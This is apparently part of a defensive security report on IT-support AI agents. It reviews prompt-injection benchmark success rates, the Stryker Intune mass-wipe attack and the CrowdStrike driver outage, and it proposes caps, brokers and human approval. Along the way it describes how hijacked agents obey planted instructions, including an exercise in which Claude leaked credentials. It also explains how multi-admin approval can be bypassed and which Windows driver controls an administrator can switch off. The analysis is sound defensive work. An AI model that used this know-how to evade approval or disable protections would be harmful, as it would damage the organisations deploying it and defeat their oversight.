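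In each test, a user asks the agent to look something up and act on it, for example by installing a program or changing a system setting. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment, and claims that the job requires the harmful step. The harms include leaking local files, deleting system files and stopping services. The tests combine nine ordinary tasks, 24 harmful goals and four variations in wording, for a total of 864 cases.

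For the main test, the researchers placed the agent directly on the page with the planted text and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 66%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's computer-use version reached 43%. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest, at 7.6%, but that figure assumes a person stops the attack whenever Operator asks for approval at the right moment. When the researchers approved everything, as an inattentive user might, the rate rose to 31%.

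GPT-4o tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 92% of the cases, far more often than it succeeded. Many attacks failed because the agent was not capable enough to complete them, which suggests that a more capable agent could be more dangerous.

Liao and colleagues found some support for this when they later tested newer models on 50 high-risk cases, this time making the agents find the page themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attack in 50% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 83%. The rate fell to 50% with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the planted text as an attack in 25 of the 50 cases, compared with three for Opus 4.5.

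The researchers picked these 50 cases because they had worked best against earlier agents, so 83% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.5 would obey planted text in general. The results do help explain the conflicting findings about stronger models. Greater ability helps an agent finish whatever it starts, including an attack, but resistance depends on recognising the attack, which does not necessarily improve with ability. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of many models, also reports no consistent link between a model's strength and its resistance. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%.

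### The low rates on Gray Swan's benchmarks

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports much lower rates for its recent models. It says single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. After 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to earlier results, the figure was 5–6%.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, they succeeded 0.5% and 5.5% of the time. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

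TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the 0.2% for Opus 5 comes from a newer benchmark than the 0.1% for Opus 4.7, so the rise doesn't mean that Claude got worse. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly reached the limit of what that one could measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that this model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the document.

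However, a company may give routine help-desk tickets to a cheaper model rather than the one most resistant to planted instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant on a Gray Swan benchmark than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces.

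Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but outside evidence supports the claim that its models resist planted text better than most. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

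### Why the tests don't form a ranking

Opus 4.5 appears in three of these tests, with very different results. The figure from Gray Swan's benchmark comes from The Decoder.

| Test | Success rate against Opus 4.5 | Attacks behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 0.5% | All attempts, including exploratory ones by less skilled participants |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% | Attacks described as "very strong" |
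| RedTeamCUA, 50 selected cases | 83% | Cases that had worked best against earlier agents |

The choice of attacks probably explains much of this difference, but the tests also had different criteria for success. In the competition, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. RedTeamCUA did not require this secrecy. On the other hand, the competition let attackers see the whole conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker could rarely do.

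How often planted instructions work also depends on where the attacker puts them. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions planted in a group chat worked against every model tested, while those in emails worked between 2% and 20% of the time. An agent that takes requests through Teams might therefore obey planted instructions more often than its score on an email test suggests. The scoring method also affects the result. In *INFUSE*, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when judged by a language model and 15.4% when measured by an automatic check.

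AI companies don't run the same tests either. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent work and shown how attack success grew with repeated attempts, while OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks on connected services. A buyer can't tell from these documents which model is safer. Comparisons are more informative when both models are given the same test, as with the Opus 5 and Muse Spark results.

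A low score can also go out of date, because developers train their models to resist known attacks while attackers look for new ones. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences with reported attack success rates of zero, so they plan to repeat the competition. Newer models can also have high rates. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), GPT-6 models controlling robot arms obeyed planted instructions in 82–91% of cases.

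None of these experiments tested an agent that repairs Windows laptops with SYSTEM rights. The false-telemetry experiments tested the most similar work, and RedTeamCUA tested the most similar damage, but both mostly used models that are now old. The Gray Swan figures cover current models but average over many kinds of task. A company that wants to know how often its own agent would obey planted instructions would have to test that agent with the company's tools and tickets.

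### What happens when the attacker tries again

A success rate of 0.1% means one success in every thousand attempts on average. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

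1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. The chance reaches 50% after about 693 attempts. Someone who can put text in a server log by visiting a website could make that many attempts with little effort, unless the failures alert the security team.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and the published results suggest that they are not. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the rates measured on Gray Swan's benchmarks.

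| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | about 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower in every case. The Opus 4.7 figures are rounded too heavily to mean much on their own, but the gap for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts is large.

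One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If 1% of an agent's tasks have a weakness that lets through one attempt in ten, and the other 99% are completely safe, the average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. But 100 attempts on the same task will almost certainly succeed if it is one of the weak ones and will always fail otherwise, so the overall success rate is about 1% instead of 9.5%. That lower rate understates the risk to a company if the attacker can choose the task.

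The independence assumption can also fail in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. A successful text may also work on other agents, and the formula does not account for this. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models. If a company runs the same model on every laptop, a text that hijacks one agent may well hijack many of the others.

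A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Willison, discussing a case in which 6,000 attempts failed, writes that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. Even if future attackers were no more skilled, zero successes in 6,000 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Willison advises against using an agent wherever prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

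### A low rate does not lower the damage bound

These tests also leave out hijacks through stolen staff accounts. A model trained to distrust text in tickets and web pages has no obvious reason to distrust instructions from a stolen account, or from an employee whom an outsider has tricked into passing them on. In an internal Anthropic exercise that used such a trick, Claude leaked cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Although Opus 5.5 resists planted text, it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

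Anthropic writes that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the potential damage grows as agents gain more access. In the earlier example of 10,000 laptops, an unlimited fleet command could cost $5,000,000. If an attacker has a 9.5% chance of hijacking the agent, the average loss is about $475,000. Making the model ten times more resistant cuts the average to about $50,000, which may justify paying for a better model, but the company could still lose $5,000,000 in an afternoon. The hourly limit would hold the loss to $25,000, even if the model obeyed the first planted instruction it read.

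## Stryker, March 2026: a device-management console erases a company's computers

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, a Michigan-based maker of surgical and medical equipment. Stryker managed its employees' computers and phones through Microsoft Intune. The attackers took over an administrator's account and used Intune's wipe command, which companies normally use on lost laptops. The attack involved no AI agent, so it is evidence of the damage that administrator rights over a company's devices make possible, but not of how a hijacked model behaves.

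### What happened on 11 March

Stryker told the US securities regulator about the attack the same day. Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a global disruption of the company's Microsoft systems and gives no date for recovery.

Most of the public detail comes from an unnamed source familiar with the attack, who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer in a report that Fixed Intel reposted. The source said the attackers compromised an administrator account, created a new Global Administrator (an account with the highest rights in Microsoft's identity system), and then wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 05:00 and 08:00 UTC (1 to 4 a.m. in Michigan). TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* and other outlets' reports repeat the figure, but they took it from BleepingComputer and don't confirm it independently.

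The evidence that the attackers used Intune is stronger. Krebs on Security (2026) also heard about the wipe command from an anonymous source on the day of the attack. A week later, CISA (2026) issued an alert, with contributions from Stryker and Microsoft, telling companies how to defend against similar attacks that misuse legitimate device-management software.

Handala, a group that the security company Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed much greater damage. It said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. Both numbers look inflated. Stryker's website listed 56,000 employees in 61 countries, according to Krebs on Security. Nearly 80,000 devices would be about 1.4 per employee, while 200,000 would be about 3.6. Handala also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data, but BleepingComputer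 reported that investigators found no sign of this. Stryker had not confirmed that Handala was responsible as of November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026*.

In Stryker's *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief executive, Kevin Lobo, refers to 40,000 wiped laptops and an unspecified number of phones. His figure is compatible with the unnamed source's if phones and other devices made up the rest.

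Early reports said the attack used no malware, and Stryker said the same until it learned more. In an entry dated 23 March, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) explains that the attackers had used a malicious file, which could not spread to other computers, to run commands that hid their activity. They still erased the computers with Intune's ordinary command, but the file helped them stay unnoticed, which tends to lengthen the time it takes to stop an attack. The same entry says Stryker's staff worked quickly to "regain access", which suggests that the company had lost control of some of its own systems. A security team that can stop an attack only by logging in to the console needs another way in if the attackers lock it out.

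### The damage and the recovery

The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Krebs on Security cites Irish news reports that Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States. Some employees who had enrolled their own phones in the company's system to read work email lost personal data when the attackers wiped the phones.

Stryker reported that hospitals had rescheduled some operations planned for the week of 16 March because implants made for individual patients had shipped late. Lobo told investors that the company also lost some urgent cases because its sales representatives could not get into hospitals.

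Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks. Whooley (2026) reports in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* that electronic ordering and most manufacturing were back by late March. Lobo says the factories returned to full operation in the week of 1 April. Ordering and distribution were also working again, according to a filing on 9 April.

Stryker has not published a total cost. MedTech Dive asked how much the attack had reduced sales, and the company declined to comment. The available figures give only a rough idea of the damage:

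- Stryker (2026) reported sales of $6.0 billion for the first quarter, up 2.6% on a year earlier. In each quarter of 2025, sales had grown by at least 10%.
- Adjusted earnings per share fell by 8.5%, which Stryker blamed on the attack, tariffs and higher interest costs together.
- An analyst at RBC Capital Markets calculated that sales fell about $317 million short of what analysts had expected.

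None of these figures is the cost of the attack. Stryker expected to recover most of the missed sales later in the year, and it kept its 2026 sales forecast. In July, Stryker (2026) reported second-quarter sales growth of 9%, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, although it was still paying for IT repairs and lost production.

Some of Stryker's business kept going because it didn't depend on the erased computers. Many hospitals already had Stryker's implants in stock, so surgeons could operate as planned, and sales staff took some orders by hand. The company's medical devices and several products that ran on Amazon's and Google's cloud services were also unaffected because, Stryker said, they were separate from its internal Microsoft environment. A company with an IT-support agent can similarly keep essential systems out of the console that the agent can use.

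### The same command in an agent's hands

An IT-support agent may need to wipe a device through the console when an employee reports a stolen laptop or leaves the company. If the agent's account can wipe any device, someone who hijacks the agent can use the same command that Stryker's attackers used.

Security software has little to detect in such an attack, because it often looks for hostile programs or unusual behaviour on a computer, and here the computer receives a valid instruction from the service that manages it. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* cites Cisco Talos researchers, who point out that the built-in wipe feature let the attackers destroy data without the malware such attacks usually need.

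Each wipe looks like ordinary administration on its own. The console would log an authorised account erasing an enrolled device, and the agent might even have a ticket that appears to justify it. The signs of an attack are hundreds of wipes a minute, at night, on machines that nobody has reported lost. An alarm could detect this, but staff would have to respond before the command reached most of the devices.

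A hijacked agent might have less power than Stryker's attackers did. They had a Global Administrator account, which can manage devices and change other people's rights. A company could let its agent read device information and restart a few services, but not wipe anything. The comparison with Stryker applies only to agents that have rights over the whole device fleet or can obtain them.

Removing the wipe command is also not enough if the agent can still send repair scripts to every computer, because a harmful script could delete files too. A company therefore has to apply its limits to every fleet command that could cause similar harm.

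### How many devices would be lost

Wiping 80,000 devices in three hours at a constant rate means wiping about 444 a minute. At that rate, Stryker would have had about 4,400 devices to restore if it had stopped the attack after ten minutes, and about 13,300 if it had stopped it after 30. Using Lobo's figure of 40,000 laptops over the same three hours, the loss after 30 minutes would be about 6,700.

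A rate cap limits how many devices a command can affect in a given period. If the console had allowed 20 wipes an hour, spread evenly, the attackers would have erased 10 devices in the first 30 minutes and 60 in three hours.

A device-group limit instead restricts which devices an account can affect. The next table compares the two for a hypothetical company with 80,000 devices and a device group of 500, assuming the attacker works at the rate reported for Stryker.

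| Limit on the wipe command | Lost in 30 minutes | Lost in 3 hours | Lost in 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,300 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| One group of 500 devices | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 devices an hour | 10 | 60 | 1,440 |
| Both | 10 | 60 | 500 |

The group limit does little to slow the attack, since the attacker could erase all 500 devices in just over a minute. But the loss stays within those 500 devices even if nobody notices for days, whereas under a rate cap it keeps growing. A company that can't be sure of a quick response, for instance over a long weekend, has good reason to use both.

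The figures without a cap depend on the attackers having worked at a steady pace. They may instead have sent most of the commands in the first few minutes, and the three hours may be how long the devices took to receive them. In that case, disabling the attackers' account after 30 minutes would have saved few devices unless someone also cancelled the waiting commands. A rate cap avoids this problem if the console holds back the commands themselves, because a long queue never forms.

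A cap also has to count the devices affected, because one script sent to 80,000 computers is a single command and a limit of 20 commands an hour would not stop it. The cap has to cover the whole company too. If each account had its own limit, an attacker who could create more accounts could erase more devices, as with the ten live response accounts in the earlier example. Some caps would also let an attacker use the whole hour's limit at once and erase 20 devices in the first minute.

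The cap must be set where the controller can't change it. For an IT-support agent, a separate broker could hold the only permission to wipe devices and reject requests above the cap.

The same broker would not have stopped Stryker's attackers, because a Global Administrator could have bypassed it and sent commands straight to Intune. To restrain such an account, Microsoft would have to build the cap into its service and prevent any Global Administrator from raising it alone. A broker can therefore firmly limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but not the damage attackers can do with a company's most powerful accounts.

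Even an attacker limited to ten wipes could do serious damage by choosing the laptops of the people who would stop the attack, or computers that run a production line. The device groups that an IT-support agent can act on should exclude these machines, even if a technician then has to repair them.

The money lost also rises faster than the number of devices. At the $500 per laptop assumed earlier, restoring 80,000 devices would cost $40 million, but this leaves out the work the company couldn't do in the meantime. Stryker could probably have replaced ten laptops with spares and kept operating, but losing tens of thousands stopped production for almost three weeks. The damage-bound formula should therefore use a higher cost per device for large attacks than for small ones, and a cap that keeps the company running saves more than the cost of restoring the laptops.

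A cap slows legitimate work. At 20 devices an hour, erasing 500 old laptops before selling them would take 25 hours, which is tolerable if the company plans ahead. If thieves took 200 laptops from a warehouse, the last would wait ten hours for its wipe command. The company might want to raise the cap in that case, but someone other than the agent has to decide.

### What CISA and Microsoft advised

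In its alert of 18 March, CISA urged companies to follow advice that Microsoft had just published on securing Intune, and to apply the same principles to other device-management products. It made three main recommendations:

- give each administrative role only the permissions it needs, including limits on which users and devices it can affect
- require login methods that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up their credentials
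- require a second administrator to approve sensitive changes, including device wipes, scripts, applications and changes to roles

Microsoft, quoted by TechTarget, suggests that companies begin by listing the accounts that permanently hold broad Intune roles, replacing those roles with narrower ones, and requiring approval for wipes, script deployment and changes to Intune roles.

Narrow roles and device groups are as useful for an AI agent as for a human administrator. An agent that supports the sales team could have a role that lets it restart services on that team's laptops, but not wipe them or access factory computers. The company would have to prevent the agent from changing the group definitions, because an agent that can add devices to its own group can give itself access to the whole fleet.

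Stronger logins protect against the kind of account theft that Stryker suffered, but they do little against prompt injection. An agent that reads a malicious ticket has already logged in, so the attacker acts through its existing session. Stronger logins for staff still help protect an agent, because staff can instruct it and approve its requests.

CISA also pointed companies to Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management. Alston & Bird, a law firm that summarised the alert, explains that this tool can grant administrator rights only when someone needs them, so an attacker who steals an account has fewer permanent rights to abuse. An IT-support agent could likewise receive the right to wipe one stolen laptop for ten minutes. This helps only if something outside the controller decides when to grant the right, because if the agent can get it whenever it asks, so can a hijacker.

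These protections work only if customers set them up. CISA tells companies to configure the approval policies and assign the narrower roles, but a company that misses the advice gains nothing from it. ServiceNow's response to the planted ticket had the same weakness.

### Multi Admin Approval, step by step

Multi Admin Approval is Intune's feature for requiring a second administrator's consent. For an IT-support agent that wants to erase a stolen laptop, the process would work roughly as follows:

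1. Beforehand, the company creates an access policy that covers device wipes and names the people who can approve them.
2. The agent asks Intune to wipe the laptop. Because the policy covers wipes, Intune does not send the command and records a request instead.
3. A human administrator checks the request, ideally by confirming with the employee that the laptop is missing, and then approves or rejects it.
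4. Intune allows the wipe only if the administrator has approved it.

Intune, rather than the model, enforces the approval requirement. A hijacker can make the agent request 80,000 wipes, but Intune won't carry them out without approval. Attacking at night is also less of an advantage, because a laptop isn't wiped if nobody answers the request.

An approval policy restricts only the actions it covers, so if it covers wipes but not scripts, a hijacker can use a script instead. The company also has to protect the policies, since an agent that can delete a policy can remove the need for approval.

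The approver should be a person, not another AI agent. A second agent running the same model might follow the same planted instructions, especially if it reads the same ticket. The person also needs evidence that the hijacker did not write, because a request to wipe a laptop could be as convincing as the diagnoses in the false-telemetry experiments. An approver who reads only the agent's explanation is relying on the agent they are supposed to check.

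### Ways around the second administrator

The Stryker attackers reportedly already had one administrator account when they created another. If Intune had required two accounts for a wipe, they might have used one to request it and the other to approve it. CISA's wording calls for approval by a second administrative account, which the same attacker could control.

Requiring approval for changes to Intune roles helps but might not close this gap, because Global Administrator is a role in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, not in Intune. A company therefore also has to control who can create powerful accounts in Entra ID and who can join the group of approvers. It could raise an alarm whenever someone adds a Global Administrator, or make new approvers wait a day before they can approve anything. Alston & Bird writes that Multi Admin Approval addresses "some of the activity" in the Stryker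 attack. This is a fair description, because the feature can't do much against someone who controls both the requesting and the approving account.

A hijacked help-desk agent might get a second account by taking over an existing one. Many such agents reset passwords, and some may also replace a lost second proof of identity. If the agent can do both for an approver, the hijacker can log in as that person and approve the agent's requests. The agent should therefore have no power over the accounts of administrators or approvers, who would need a human's help when they can't log in.

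Approval also fails when the approver stops reading the requests. The damage a careless approval can do depends on how many devices the request covers. If each request covers one device and takes 30 seconds to approve, three hours of careless clicking would erase 360 devices, and erasing 80,000 would take about 667 hours. But if the agent can put all the devices into a single request, one click could erase them all. Companies should limit the number of devices in a request and show the approver that number.

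Urgent requests create pressure to skip approval. When an employee reports a stolen laptop at night, the data on it may be at risk until someone wakes up to approve the wipe. The company could keep approvers on call, but this is expensive for a small firm. It could also exempt emergencies from approval, but if the agent decides what counts as an emergency, a hijacker could use the exemption to avoid approval.

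A better option is to let the agent take less destructive steps by itself, such as locking a stolen phone or blocking the employee's account until morning. Staff can easily reverse both. Even these actions need a cap, because locking out every employee at once would also stop the company from working.

The company could also let the agent wipe a limited number of devices without approval, such as 20 an hour, and require a technician to approve any more. The agent could then wipe an ordinary stolen laptop immediately. A hijacker could still wipe 20 devices an hour, so the company has to decide whether it can accept that loss, and it should always require approval to wipe any device whose loss it could not accept.

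None of these controls helps if an attacker can break into the console's own software. Business Standard reports that in April 2026 attackers were exploiting a flaw in FortiClient EMS, a device-management product from the security company Fortinet. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency warned that the flaw could let someone without a login run commands on the server. So some protection has to come from outside the console, such as backups it can't delete and essential machines it doesn't manage.

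## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a faulty file for a kernel driver stops millions of computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file for its kernel driver that made Windows computers crash, then crash again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to companies that run critical services, such as airlines. The outage was an accident and involved no AI agent, but it shows how much damage a trusted party can do through a driver, and IT-support agents often install drivers.

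### What a kernel driver is

A driver is software that extends the operating system, usually so that it can work with a piece of hardware such as a graphics card. Many drivers run inside the kernel. When an ordinary application crashes, Windows closes it and everything else keeps running, because the application has its own area of memory. A kernel driver shares memory with the kernel. If it tries to read an invalid address, the rest of the system may no longer be sound, so Windows stops the whole computer and shows a blue error screen. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) says that code in the kernel "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application", and this is true of every operating system.

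Security companies accept this risk because a kernel driver can see every program that starts and every file that a program writes, and can block either. It can also load early in start-up, before malware that tries to run ahead of the security software. Microsoft lists speed and resistance to tampering as further reasons. Security companies want their products to keep working even when an attacker has administrator rights, but a kernel driver doesn't guarantee this, because Microsoft doesn't treat the separation between administrators and the kernel as a security boundary.

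### One value too many

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer, and the sensor includes a kernel driver. CrowdStrike issues new versions of the sensor and, between versions, sends small files that list patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. These files hold configuration data, not program code.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because CrowdStrike's tests, and the first patterns it released in March and April, had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the driver never had to read the missing value.

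The file of 19 July contained a pattern that did need the 21st value. The next time a named pipe triggered a check, the driver read past the end of its list of 20 values, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic validator for such files was also designed for a sensor that supplied 21 values, so it passed the file. The driver itself did not check that it was reading within the list, and CrowdStrike added that check six days later.

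Microsoft's certification tests didn't catch the fault either. CrowdStrike puts each new version of the sensor through them with the data files current at the time, but it released the July file long after introducing the feature. A rule about which drivers a computer may load does not cover the data those drivers read later, so an IT-support agent that cannot install a driver might still be able to crash a computer by changing the configuration of one already installed.

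### Withdrawn in 78 minutes, repaired over days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). If the 8.5 million devices received it at a steady rate during those 78 minutes, about 109,000 would have received it each minute. Computers that were off or offline for the whole period were not affected.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others had already saved it to disk. Each time one of them started, the driver loaded early, read the file and crashed Windows, usually before the sensor could download a correction. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the fix as starting each machine in safe mode, which loads only essential drivers, and deleting the file.

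For many computers, this meant someone had to sit at the keyboard. Microsoft published instructions and scripts and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. An IT-support agent would have been little use for this work, because its tools for repairing laptops run inside Windows, which would not start.

More than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online by the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to normal. These percentages include sensors that never received the file, so the share of crashed computers still out of action on 24 July was probably more than 3%.

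In the damage-bound formula, the 78 minutes are the time to stop, which doesn't measure how long the harm lasted. The cost left after recovery depends heavily on whether a company can repair its machines remotely. Suppose a bad driver stops all 10,000 laptops in the earlier example, and each needs half an hour of a technician's time. The repairs would take 5,000 hours of work. If the company has 20 technicians who work eight hours a day, they can repair 320 laptops a day and will need a little over 31 working days to finish.

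Waiting for repairs costs more than the technicians' work. The average laptop is out of use for about 16 working days, and the total is roughly 156,000 lost laptop-days. If the same driver had stopped only 1,000 laptops, the average wait would have been about a day and a half, and the total about 1,560 laptop-days. Ten times as many broken laptops cause a hundred times as much lost time, because the longer queue also makes the average wait ten times as long. The queue is another reason, along with the Stryker case, to assume a higher cost per device for large attacks.

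### Which drivers Windows will load

Windows has four main controls that could stop a hijacked agent from loading a harmful driver.

| Control | What it refuses | Can a local administrator turn it off? | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver signing | Kernel drivers without Microsoft's certification, apart from an approved list of older ones | Yes, by restarting after a change in Windows | A certified driver with an undiscovered flaw |
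| Vulnerable-driver blocklist | Specific drivers with known flaws or malicious behaviour | Yes, unless another feature keeps it on | A flawed driver that isn't on the list |
| Memory integrity | Kernel code without a valid signature, including code created while Windows is running | Yes, unless the company has locked the setting in firmware | A faulty driver with a valid signature |
| Application-control policy | Any driver or program that the company's policy doesn't allow | Yes, unless the company has digitally signed the policy | A flawed driver that the company has approved |

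None of these measures would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because the driver was certified and customers had chosen to install it. The measures are more useful against an agent that tries to install its own driver.

A driver's digital signature shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Before Microsoft signs a driver, it checks the developer's identity, scans the driver for malware and requires compatibility test results. For years, Windows also accepted drivers from an older scheme in which outside companies issued the signing certificates. Waxman (2026) explains in *Advancing Windows driver security* that this scheme gave no assurance about the code's security, and that developers had to guard their own signing keys, some of which were stolen. Microsoft closed the scheme in 2021 but kept trusting its drivers by default until April 2026.

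Before enforcing the new rule on a computer, Windows monitors which drivers it uses. It starts blocking old ones only after 250 hours of use and three restarts, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*. Waxman had originally announced 100 hours. If a driver that breaks the rule loads during this period, the count resets to zero, so a computer that regularly uses an old driver may never reach the blocking stage.

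Turning the rule off used to require a change to Secure Boot, a firmware feature that checks the software a computer starts with. Since the July 2026 update, an administrator can turn it off from within Windows and restart. This helps companies whose old equipment has stopped working. But an agent with administrator rights can do the same, so the rule cannot be relied on to restrain it.

A valid signature also doesn't make a driver safe. Because Microsoft's requirements for kernel code are strict, attackers look for flaws in legitimate signed drivers and use them to run their own code in the kernel. Microsoft's vulnerable driver blocklist is meant to stop this. It is on by default in Windows 11 and stays in force while memory integrity is on, so an administrator who wants to disable it has to turn off memory integrity as well.

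However, Microsoft warns that the list isn't complete. It usually updates the list only once or twice a year, and it holds back some entries to avoid breaking customers' computers. One driver used by backup software had a flaw with a 2023 catalogue number, but Windows did not start blocking it until 14 April 2026. Some backup programs could then no longer open their saved disk images, according to Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* (2026). These programs might still make new backups, but a company could have trouble restoring from them until it updated the software. After a change to the blocklist, a company should test that it can restore a backup, not only that the backup job finishes.

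Memory integrity checks kernel code outside the kernel, in an area that the hypervisor protects and a compromised kernel can't alter. An administrator can normally turn the feature off, but a company can lock it. Microsoft's *Enable virtualization-based protection of code integrity* says that turning it off then requires somebody to first disable Secure Boot in the computer's firmware menu. A hijacked agent can't do that from inside Windows unless the company has also given it a tool for changing firmware settings remotely.

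Microsoft's recommended settings leave the lock off, so a company has to turn it on. The lock makes recovery harder if an incompatible driver stops Windows from starting, which is a good reason to try the feature on a few test computers first. The lock also doesn't protect a virtual machine if the agent administers the host computer, because the host can turn off memory integrity from outside the virtual machine.

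The strictest control is an application-control policy. The company lists the drivers and programs it allows, and Windows blocks the rest. The kernel enforces the policy from early in start-up. If the company signs the policy, changing it requires both administrator rights and access to the company's signing process, according to Microsoft's *App Control and virtualization-based protection of code integrity*. An agent with full rights over a laptop still lacks access to the signing process if the signing key is kept elsewhere. Microsoft advises also using memory integrity, because an attacker who breaks into the kernel could otherwise disable the policy.

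If someone with administrator rights tampers with a signed policy, the computer fails to start or shows a blue screen, as Microsoft's *Use signed policies to protect App Control for Business against tampering* explains. This is sensible if the main worry is a hidden intruder, since a laptop that won't start is better than one that an attacker secretly controls. But a hijacker who only wants to cause disruption can disable the laptop by tampering with the policy. The policy therefore reduces the risk of theft and spying through a hostile driver, but it doesn't reduce the number of laptops that technicians might have to repair.

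Most help desks would be safer if the agent could not choose drivers. The agent could report that a laptop's network adapter needs a driver, and a broker could install the version that the company has approved or that Windows Update offers. Microsoft releases drivers on Windows Update gradually and watches for problems. As with any broker, the agent's own account must lack administrator rights.

### Moving security products out of the kernel

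The outage might have been much milder if less of Falcon had run in the kernel. Microsoft recommends that security companies keep only a small driver there, to collect information and block threats, and do everything else in ordinary programs. In that design, an ordinary program would have read the July file and crashed, and Windows could have restarted the program while the computer kept working.

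In September 2024, Microsoft's David Weston wrote that the company would develop ways for security products to do more outside the kernel, according to Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024). CrowdStrike had said in August that it would use such features as they became available, but that much work remained before a strong security product could work without a kernel driver.

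At Microsoft's request, antivirus makers in its partner programme also commit to testing how they would respond to an incident, according to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*. Microsoft works with them to define and follow practices for releasing updates safely.

These changes make another accident like CrowdStrike's less likely, but they protect less against a hijacked agent. Even if every security product stopped running in the kernel, hardware would still need drivers, and an agent with administrator rights could still try to install a bad one. The tighter rules on signing are more relevant to that risk, although the July 2026 change weakened them.

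### Releasing a change in stages

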